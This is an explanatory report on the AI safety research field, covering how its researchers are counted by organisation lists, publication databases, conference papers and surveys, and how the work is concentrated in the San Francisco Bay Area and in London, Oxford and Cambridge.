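# Where AI safety researchers are and who they are

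## What counts as the AI safety field and how its members are counted

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained model (interpretability), test what a model can do and how it behaves (evaluations), or change the training so that the model acts as people intend (alignment). AI governance research deals with laws, institutions and company rules. People do this work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also work at non-profit groups, most of them small, in university departments, and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

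*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the young field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human life, and to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which reframed this concern as five engineering problems. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, has heavily influenced the field. AI ethics is a second research community with different roots and its own conferences. It focuses mainly on fairness, accountability and the harms that AI does to people now.

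AI safety has no register of researchers, no licence and no professional body. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, also found no authoritative journal or agreed standard for deciding what belongs to the field. Any estimate of how many safety researchers work in China, or how many are women, therefore depends on who is counted as a safety researcher.

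### Drawing the boundary

Published definitions of AI safety differ considerably. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines it narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. ETO's definition is much broader and includes all research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It covers robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes most research on public policy, and therefore most of AI governance.

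A paper on a credit-scoring model that rates applicants of one race unfairly counts as safety research under ETO's rules, since the designers presumably did not intend illegal discrimination. Silva's rules classify it as ethics. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for dropping this distinction and counting every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, with each effort judged on its merits.

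The choice of definition strongly affects the field's apparent size and makeup. Silva's study found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The widest definition puts both groups in one field, and the papers now labelled safety make up about a third of it. Any difference between the two communities in gender, nationality or training would then change the field's profile, even though nobody had joined or left.

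### Lists of organisations

The most direct method is to list the organisations that do safety work and add up their staff. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, did this in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It estimates that 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) work on technical safety in 67 active organisations, and that about 500 work on non-technical safety, including policy, governance and advocacy, in 49. McAleese's estimates for 2022 had been 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

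Slightly different totals also circulate. The first version of McAleese's post on the forum LessWrong gave 620 technical FTEs in 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs in 45. A reader noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research, a non-profit research group, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. This was a mistake, and the corrected table has one row for Apart, with 30 people. The non-technical table still adds up to 489, although the text above it now gives 500.

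McAleese found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. McAleese also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. To estimate each group's headcount, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn entries and published work, then made what the post's comment thread calls "an intuitive guess". The figures are one careful person's estimates, so a difference of twenty or thirty people between two versions means little.

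More than half the active entries on the technical list have five people or fewer. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, with 31. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85 people, about 14% of the total. Fifteen university groups have roughly 130 more.

Readers objected that these numbers are too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley wrote that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety more or less full time in ordinary computer science departments. The researcher also put the centre's technical staff at about 18, while the list has 10, and pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups, including one in Beijing that openly calls itself an AI safety group.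 Another commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30.

One reader argued that the true number of technical researchers is probably 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's 2025 figure, or 900 to 1,200. The 2025 edition had raised the 2022 edition's figures for past years, for example from fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 to more than 100, and the reader inferred that the present figure also misses people already at work. But part of that increase comes from a change in McAleese's model. The old model assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The new one assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This shortcut also makes the published growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, unreliable for the early years.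 The reports from inside Berkeley and DeepMind are better evidence of an undercount than the reader's extrapolation.

The non-technical count, by contrast, may be too high. The list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one member thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which deal largely with AI's present effects on society, and 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, a regulator. But it has no row for Anthropic's policy staff, though OpenAI and DeepMind each have one. The total of "1,100 people in AI safety" therefore combines a fairly strict definition of technical work with a loose definition of non-technical work.

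McAleese's later posts, which run into 2026, include no new edition, so the best list still dates from September 2025. If the field's growth trend has held, it has added more than a hundred technical staff since then.

### Publication databases

Counting articles avoids relying on what organisations call themselves. ETO runs a classifier over a database of scholarly publications and reports how many of the AI safety articles have authors in each country. To build the classifier, staff at ETO's parent centre read articles and marked them as safety or not. The team then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, that reproduced those judgements with at least 74% precision. They used the rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a model on the result. ETO asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

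The table gives ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles, and a dash marks a country outside the top ten on that measure.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Share of top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
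| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | – |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | 3% |
| South Korea | – | – | – | 2% |

ETO counts an article toward a country if at least one author lists an employer there, according to its *Documentation*. An article with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. Nationality is not considered, so an article by a researcher from Beijing who works at Stanford counts for the United States. Articles with no recorded affiliation are included in the world total but not in any country's count, which lowers every country's share.

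ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. The 12% figure for China therefore leaves out work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese, and ETO warns against drawing firm conclusions from its figures about the country's total output.

Successive ETO editions can't be compared to find a trend in the American share of AI safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put that share at 40% of about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% of about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The latest share, for 2019 to 2024, is 21%. China's share was 12% in all three. These figures can't reflect a steep American decline, because 30% of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should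 have raised that number, but it fell to 11,829.

Changes to the database are the more likely cause. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, a 2025 overhaul corrected millions of author affiliations, which lowered some countries' counts, and removed a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of the publications. The current edition can be used to compare countries with one another, but not to measure change since the older editions.

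The articles also come from a different population than the one on McAleese's list. Carnegie Mellon University leads ETO's ranking of organisations with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The top ten companies include IBM, Tencent and Robert Bosch, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Bosch, a German engineering firm that makes car parts, has good reason to study whether a vision system fails in fog. ETO's definition of AI safety research includes such work, though few people on a frontier lab's alignment team would consider the researchers who do it colleagues.

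### Conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at a few large annual conferences, so a count of papers there can use a tighter definition than ETO's and still include researchers at ordinary universities. A public tracker released in 2026 covers the three biggest conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards into four classes, with reliability and ethics separate from safety. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS.

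Silva used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the main venues for language research and AI ethics, and found nearly the same trend. Silva's figure rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the tracker's rose from 0.7% to 6.1%. This agreement is reassuring, but less so because both projects used similar definitions and models from the same developer, DeepSeek.

Silva checked such labels by having a second model, from Google's Gemma family, repeat the first step, which only separates safety and ethics from everything else. The two models agreed on 98% of papers. The next step separates papers with safety as a real aim from those that mention it in passing. Agreement on this step, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect). It cut the number of safety papers by almost a third, from 3,172 to 2,182. A slightly broader definition of "a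 real aim" would add several hundred papers.

Counting papers by keyword gives another total. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those containing any of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Their safety class is larger than Silva's, partly because it includes robustness and explainability, even though they lacked the 2025 papers from two of the biggest conferences.

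The 6,442 papers have 20,690 authors, of whom 9,634 wrote only on safety, sixteen times McAleese's number of technical FTEs. Most of these authors appear only once, so a doctoral student who helped with a single paper on adversarial attacks counts as much as someone who has worked only on safety for a decade. Among authors with two or more papers in the collection, 1,233 wrote only on safety, which is close to the top of the range that McAleese's critic proposed. The two numbers measure different things, so the match may be luck, but it suggests that a committed core of around a thousand people is plausible.

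The tracker directly tests how much a list of organisations misses. It searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to confirm every match. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a tie, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers in 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The organised safety community's output grew thirtyfold, but most of the growth in safety papers came from people outside it.

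Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, so the fall from "over half" deserves little weight, but the 2026 figure is solid. The search also misses some ties, which its makers estimate at about a tenth of affiliations. Even if it missed a third of all ties, more than three-quarters of the 2026 papers would come from researchers with no visible link to the institutions that people usually mean by "the AI safety field".

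Conference counts also miss some researchers, because a lot of safety research appears only as preprints, company reports or posts on LessWrong and similar forums. Researchers at small non-profits and frontier labs are the most likely to skip peer review, since they don't need academic publications to keep their jobs. They are easy to find through a list of organisations, but such a list tends to miss university researchers, who are easy to find through conference papers.

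### One country under two counts

China's share of the field varies widely with the counting method. McAleese's technical list has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs (1.7%). In ETO's data, China has 12% of the articles and 16% of the most cited ones.

Much of the gap comes from how each source defines AI safety. ETO includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, which large engineering faculties produce in quantity, and Tsinghua alone has 588 articles. Hardly any of the people who wrote them work at an organisation with "AI safety" in its name, so they don't appear on McAleese's list. ETO also counts articles, while McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs). An article with one Chinese author among six counts fully for China. A researcher who spends a fifth of the week on safety and the rest on other machine learning should count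 as a fifth of an FTE, but is usually missing from McAleese's list.

Someone who searches English-language websites for safety organisations will find two-person groups in Berkeley before a laboratory in Beijing. Adding about seven missed Chinese groups the size of Yang's, or 71 FTEs, would raise China's share of the technical list to 12%. China's share is already 7% on the non-technical list, where McAleese found four Chinese organisations with 35 FTEs between them.

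Both figures can therefore be right, because they measure different things. Few people in China seem to work full time at organizations devoted to preventing serious harm from advanced AI, though surely more than ten do. Many Chinese researchers publish on making AI systems dependable, probably more than ETO can identify. A claim that "China does 2% of AI safety" or "12% of AI safety" is meaningful only if the speaker says which group they are counting. The same applies to India, which ranks fifth in ETO's table but has no identifiable entry on McAleese's technical list.

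### What surveys add

Papers and team pages give researchers' names and employers but not their race, age, schooling or family background, and first names are an unreliable guide to gender. Most of what is known about these characteristics therefore comes from voluntary questionnaires, such as the company AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers and the Effective Altruism Survey, or from MATS application forms.

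A survey of this kind only counts people who see the link and choose to answer. Suppose a field has 1,000 members, of whom 200 are women, and that 30% of the women reply but only 20% of the men. The survey then collects answers from 60 women and 160 men, which makes the field look 27% women when it is actually 20%. If the two response rates were swapped, the figure would be 14%. The answers alone don't show which group was more likely to reply, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. In the first case, if everyone became twice as likely to reply, the figure would still be 27%.

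Who answers a survey also depends on where the link is posted. A questionnaire posted on LessWrong, the website where people developed many early arguments about AI risk, will over-represent the site's readers. They may differ from a robustness researcher in Seoul in age, politics and education.

Pollsters correct for such distortions by weighting answers to match a census, but AI safety has no census. The best available check is a rough comparison of the respondents with an organisation list, for instance to see whether people from frontier labs make up about 14% of respondents, as they do on McAleese's list.

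Skipped questions also make survey figures less reliable. If 150 of 200 respondents answer a question about race and 30 of them say they are Asian, the reported figure would usually be 20%. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 50 who skipped the question are Asian, to 40%, if all of them are. People seldom skip questions at random. Many groups in the field have fewer than six members, so a combination of age, country and ethnicity can be enough to identify someone, and people with the rarest combinations have the most reason not to answer.

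Application records cover every applicant to a single programme, so they don't depend on who happened to see a survey link. They can also show at which stage of selection a group drops out, which a survey of established researchers cannot. But they leave out people who had not heard of the programme, did not think they stood a chance, or could not have taken the time off.

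## The San Francisco Bay Area

The San Francisco Bay Area is the largest hub of AI safety research, with many safety organisations, funders and training programmes close together. Most of the work happens in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, and in Berkeley, 13 miles away, where many of the non-profits are based. Stanford University, to the south, has a smaller cluster.

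### How much of the field is there

The table lists the 14 organisations with at least 15 technical FTEs on the corrected version of McAleese's September 2025 list, with their headquarters added.

| Organisation | What it is | Technical FTEs | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 40 | Bay Area |
| METR | Non-profit that tests frontier models | 31 | Bay Area |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 | Bay Area |
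| MATS | Fellowship for new researchers | 20 | Bay Area |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University centre | 20 | Bay Area |
| Constellation | Shared offices and fellowships | 18 | Bay Area |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | 15 | Bay Area |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit research group | 15 | Bay Area |
| Transluce | Non-profit that builds tools for examining models | 15 | Bay Area |
| AI Security Institute | Government body | 50 | Britain |
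| Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | 30 | Britain |
| Apollo Research | Group that tests models for deception | 19 | Britain |
| Apart Research | Non-profit research group | 30 | Mostly remote |
| David Krueger's group | University group | 15 | Canada |

The Bay Area has 203 of these 347 FTEs (59%) and Britain has 99 (29%). The first version of the list gave Apart Research 40 people instead of 30, which would make the total 357 and the shares 57% and 28%. McAleese's list places Krueger's group in Cambridge, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, lists Krueger's employer as the University of Montreal. Even if both that group and Apart belonged to Britain, and Apart had 40 people, Britain would have 154 FTEs, still fewer than the Bay Area.

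These 14 organisations account for more than half of the technical FTEs on the list. The Bay Area has a third of the total even without counting smaller groups, several of which are in Berkeley. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of an untrustworthy model, has 10 FTEs; the Center for Human-Compatible AI has 10; and the university groups of Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song have a combined 14. Including these four groups, the Bay Area has 39% of the total.

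Many people work away from their employer's headquarters. Google DeepMind has safety researchers in California, Anthropic and OpenAI have staff in London, and MATS runs its fellowship in both places. McAleese gives only one number per organisation, so the list doesn't show how many of these people work in each region. It also includes 38 staff at MATS and Constellation, who mostly run programmes and offices. Without them, the Bay Area's share of the larger organisations falls to a little over half, though the list omits the fellows and visitors who do research in those offices.

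The biggest uncertainty is the size of the labs' safety teams. McAleese estimated it from research agendas and published work, tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and counted 15 people at OpenAI. In 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, put the number at about 200 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). Kolter's figure includes the alignment team and the people who build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave, and carry out investigations. McAleese would probably have left out most of the people outside the alignment team.

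In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. That is 3.4% of the four companies' 11,000 or more employees, and over four times the 85 people McAleese found at three of them. Olson's tally doesn't define a safety job, and Mentat warns that it could combine alignment research with content moderation and policy. xAI reportedly accounts for only two or three of the people counted, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

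Olson's total still gives a rough check on the headquarters tally. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If Anthropic has only the 40 on McAleese's list and DeepMind has the rest, the Bay Area's share of the larger organisations is about 60%. If DeepMind has only the 30 on the list and Anthropic has the rest, the share is just over three-quarters. Both figures give the labs too much weight, because they combine a loose count of lab staff with a strict count of everyone else. But the Bay Area would still have a majority among the larger technical organisations after any plausible correction.

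Governance work is much less concentrated in the Bay Area. People who study laws and institutions have good reason to work near governments. The twelve organisations on McAleese's non-technical list with 15 or more FTEs have 279 in total. Only two are clearly in the Bay Area, the funder Open Philanthropy and the AI Objectives Institute, and they have 31 FTEs between them. Britain has 105, and the largest entry is the European AI Office in Brussels.

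### How the hub formed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky developed the early case for AI risk, was the first safety organisation in the region. It moved there in February 2005, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. According to its announcement, preserved on the Alignment Forum's wiki page about the hub's history, *The SF Bay Area*, it moved partly to be near its donors and also hoped to find new team members and collaborators. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had finished moving from New York to San Francisco by February 2013, according to the same page. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, became one of the field's main funders and is now called Coefficient Giving.

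Universities and companies soon gave researchers more reasons to come. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015. A year later the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and MATS began that year with help from a Stanford group that studied existential risks.

Newer organisations often grew out of older ones. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where a project that tested frontier models became METR. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood Research and ran it for two years. He now runs Constellation and still chairs Redwood's board, according to Redwood Research's page *Nate Thomas*. Founders who already have colleagues, donors and possible recruits in Berkeley have little reason to start their next group in another city.

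The Bay Area would probably have become a hub for AI safety research even without MIRI, because Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley made it a world centre of AI research, which would have given people who wanted to make AI safer a reason to go there. MIRI's arrival may better explain why so many of the non-profits ended up in Berkeley, where a rationalist community had gathered around MIRI and the website LessWrong.

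Some organisations left the Bay Area or considered leaving. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours moved there from Britain in 2016 and 2017, then returned in 2019. During the pandemic, MIRI considered moving to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity describes going through a list of acquaintances with some housemates and finding five who might follow the institute to New Hampshire. The employee also estimated that the Bay Area's rationalist community had at least 400 people, by counting about 38 shared houses, assuming five residents in each, and doubling the total because roughly half the community lived in such houses.

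MIRI eventually stayed in Berkeley. *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion* explains that the institute had become unsure of its strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about its needs in two or five years. This explanation had little to do with Berkeley's merits. An organisation may therefore stay in a hub because leaving is expensive, even when its staff would not choose the place again.

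### What keeps it growing

Constellation shows how quickly the hub is growing. Its offices take up five floors of a building in downtown Berkeley and house people from dozens of organisations. *Site Operations Lead*, a Constellation job advert from early 2025, put the number of people working there each week at over 100. Two adverts from 2026, *Program Coordinator (UX)* and *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, put it at over 200 and over 250 respectively. These are round numbers in recruitment material, but they suggest that attendance at least doubled in about a year.

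Many of the people who come are new to the field. Constellation's five-month Astra programme pays fellows $8,400 a month and gives each a research budget of about $15,000 a month (*Astra Fellowship*). Fellows must work in Berkeley, where senior researchers advise them. Another 27 people came in summer 2026 for the first Generator Residency, which trains organisers, chiefs of staff and other generalists (*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*). Constellation also funds established safety researchers to visit for three to six months and gives new organisations office space.

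These programmes bring newcomers close to possible employers. Constellation reports that dozens of former participants have taken safety jobs at organisations such as METR, Anthropic and the British and American safety institutes. It doesn't say how many people took part, or how many would have found such jobs anyway. Someone who can win a competitive fellowship is likely to have good prospects in any city.

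Employers also find it easier to hire people they have met. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that applications from strangers created extra work because the applicants needed vetting. Someone who eats lunch with the staff of six organisations has a clear advantage over an equally able applicant in Nairobi or Warsaw. This preference may save employers time, but it also rewards people for moving to the hub, and the advantage of moving grows as more people do it.

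Job changes also spread knowledge between organisations. The MIRI employee who wrote *Location Discussion Takeaways* and Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding of LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. MIRI's presence first drew Habryka to the region, and he thought it very unlikely that the new LessWrong would have existed if he had not met a fellow founder socially. This was the only such story the MIRI employee knew well enough to tell. The story is good evidence that chance meetings can matter, but it doesn't show how often they do.

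Another attraction is that people from rival companies talk to each other. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (October 2026) described a picnic about slowing AI development. The organiser chose the park because it lies between the Anthropic and OpenAI offices. A couple of dozen people came from start-ups, large technology companies, non-profits and activist groups. One had turned down a nearly $200,000 software job at Amazon for a safety fellowship that paid a third as much.

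People who don't want to live in the region also go there to reach the labs. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters that same month and briefed its technical staff. Protesters go for the same reason. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) follows an activist who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

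The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that taught reasoning skills at workshops, came closest to measuring the benefit of moving. Its 2017 impact report, which the Alignment Forum page cites, found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's "expected impact" had risen. But CFAR was assessing its own alumni, and the finding can't separate the effect of the place from the unusual commitment of people who move across a country for a cause. The finding was also partly circular if a job at a Berkeley non-profit counted as impact.

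### The costs of concentration

Housing is the most obvious cost. In 2017 a three-bedroom house on Ward Street, then the centre of rationalist life in Berkeley, rented for $4,100 a month, according to an advert quoted on the Alignment Forum page. That price is nine years old and is for a single house. High rents are hardest on people without savings or a lab salary, and they raise the wages non-profits must pay. Foreign researchers also need a visa.

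Critics of the hub also complained of loneliness. Around 2017, some community members said that newcomers arrived hoping to make friends and found a few well-connected people whom everyone wanted to meet. These accounts suggest that living near several hundred like-minded people doesn't guarantee access to them, but they are personal, predate the field's recent growth, and may not describe Berkeley now.

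Dependence on the labs is a more serious problem. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 55 of the 203 Bay Area FTEs in the table, or 27%. With Kolter's figure for OpenAI, they account for 240 of 388, or 62%. The better percentage depends on what counts as safety work, but the two companies are clearly among the region's largest safety employers, and they profit from the systems that their safety staff may find dangerous.

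An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible way for a company to influence research without forbidding anything. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought this would be harder now.

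A lab can also reorganise its safety work at will. OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI, although Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on these risks were "being increasingly marginalized" there.

Concentration can also make it easier to leave a lab. *Location Discussion Takeaways* quotes Adam Scholl, who pointed out that the Bay Area has many well-paid jobs, so a person can change employers without losing a home and a circle of friends. Resigning would be harder for a safety researcher at the only AI company in a small city. If the non-profits moved away, the labs would still be major employers, and a researcher who objected to a lab's conduct would have fewer alternatives nearby.

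The third worry is that people who live and work together come to share assumptions. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a community in which funders, lab employees and non-profit researchers are often friends, former colleagues or couples. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. A researcher who thinks a popular line of work is mistaken may therefore have to say so to a friend, a likely employer and a possible funder at once.

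These ties are well documented, but their effect on research is not. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and certain grant-makers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations in detail. Researchers might also have chosen the subject because it looked promising. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, so at least one large employer could change course. Even if Hendrycks is right, shared funders and online forums could produce the same fashions among people who live thousands of miles apart.

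### Whether the field needs more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes shared offices for safety researchers in cities with many technology workers, such as Seattle, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal. Each would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote employees, and host local events. The essay's best argument is that a new graduate can move to Berkeley for a fellowship, but a mid-career engineer with a mortgage, a working partner and children at school often can't. If most safety jobs require such a move, the field loses experienced people who are willing to do the work.

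The essay also argues that distance protects variety. It says that the British and Bay Area communities have different identities and priorities, and that the resulting debate improves the work of both, but it does not compare their research to support this. Staff at a new office might still share Berkeley's assumptions if the same funders paid for it and its founders had trained at the same fellowships.

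Several of the objections come from the essay itself. A good shared office takes time and money to set up, and the people able to run one have other valuable things to do. A city without a safety community has few people to fill the office, but the community may never grow without an office. The most important objection is that a new hub could attract people who would have been more productive in the Bay Area, London or Washington and would otherwise have gone there.

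Defenders of the concentration in the Bay Area give that last point great weight. *Changes in Community Dynamics* accepts that a wider spread would be healthier in principle, but argues that advanced AI development is so concentrated in the Bay Area, and alignment so urgent, that reorganising the community would not be worth it. *Location Discussion Takeaways* suggests that the in-person community might fall apart without a main hub. Its author disliked living in the Bay Area but recommended staying for this reason, while admitting that local groups elsewhere might be stronger if their members did not keep moving to Berkeley.

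The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who favour staying together mainly oppose moving organisations that are already in Berkeley, while those who favour more hubs want to reach people who will never move there. An office in Seattle does no harm to the Bay Area if its members are local engineers whose families keep them in the city, but it could if they are 23-year-olds who turned down a place at Constellation.

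A new office can investigate this by asking its members where they would have gone without it. The risk is also smaller in a city that already has a safety community. A reader of the hubs essay thought that Boston, with its universities and existing researchers, should have had a dedicated hub long ago, but that Seattle should wait until more people there were involved.

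## London, Oxford and Cambridge

The second-largest hub of AI safety research is in southern England. London has most of the jobs, while Oxford and Cambridge, each about an hour away by train, have the older university centres. Donors and non-profits did much to build the Bay Area's safety community, whereas in England philosophers at Oxford took the first steps, followed by the company DeepMind and then the British government.

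### From philosophy to government

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its small staff studied risks that could end human civilisation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought arguments about the risks of AI to a wide audience. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, began inside FHI and became independent in 2021.

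The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring. The faculty later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. FHI could not grow without the faculty's consent, however many donors it had, whereas a non-profit in Berkeley that loses one donor can look for another.

Cambridge's centres had a broader scope from the start. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. It studies pandemics and climate change as well as AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, and much of its work concerns the ethics and culture of AI. McAleese's list gives the two centres 28 FTEs, but it probably overcounts the Leverhulme Centre, and the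 true total may be closer to nine.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded. Google bought the company in 2014 but kept its headquarters in London. It now employs around 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, though only a small fraction work on safety.

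The government was the last to get involved. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November, he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

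The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a team on criminal misuse. The institute still lists alignment, autonomy and the control of misaligned systems among its research areas, and it has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams for alignment research. Fortune's (2025) conclusion that it no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control has therefore not held up. Fortune also concluded that it had dropped societal risks such as bias. The institute does not list bias among its research areas, but it does study how AI could influence people's views.

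### The AI Security Institute as an employer

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before their release, and tries to break the safeguards that companies put on them. It has tested more than 30 models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). It had about 200 staff in June 2026, over 100 of them technical, according to its job advert, *Director AISI*. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only the technical staff. McAleese's 2025 estimate of 75, including 25 in governance, now looks much too low.

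The institute has £66 million a year to spend. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth as much. In October 2026 the government announced an AI package with another £120 million for the institute (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*). That would cover almost two years at the present rate of spending.

Pay at the institute is high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000. The advert for a director offered £100,000 to £162,500, with an employer's pension contribution of almost 29%. Anthropic offered £145,000 for a personal assistant in London (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*). Many of the institute's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their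 time at the institute a "tour of duty".

Ordinary civil service hiring would have been too slow for such people, who expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024. The commission let the institute fill a small number of specialist posts without open competition, as long as candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission later raised the limit and extended the method to other organisations.

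These exceptions help a government body compete with companies that hire in days. They also remove a safeguard against hiring through personal contacts, which matters in a field where many people know each other. The commission monitors the exceptions and publishes those for senior roles, but it has not shown whether they changed who gets hired.

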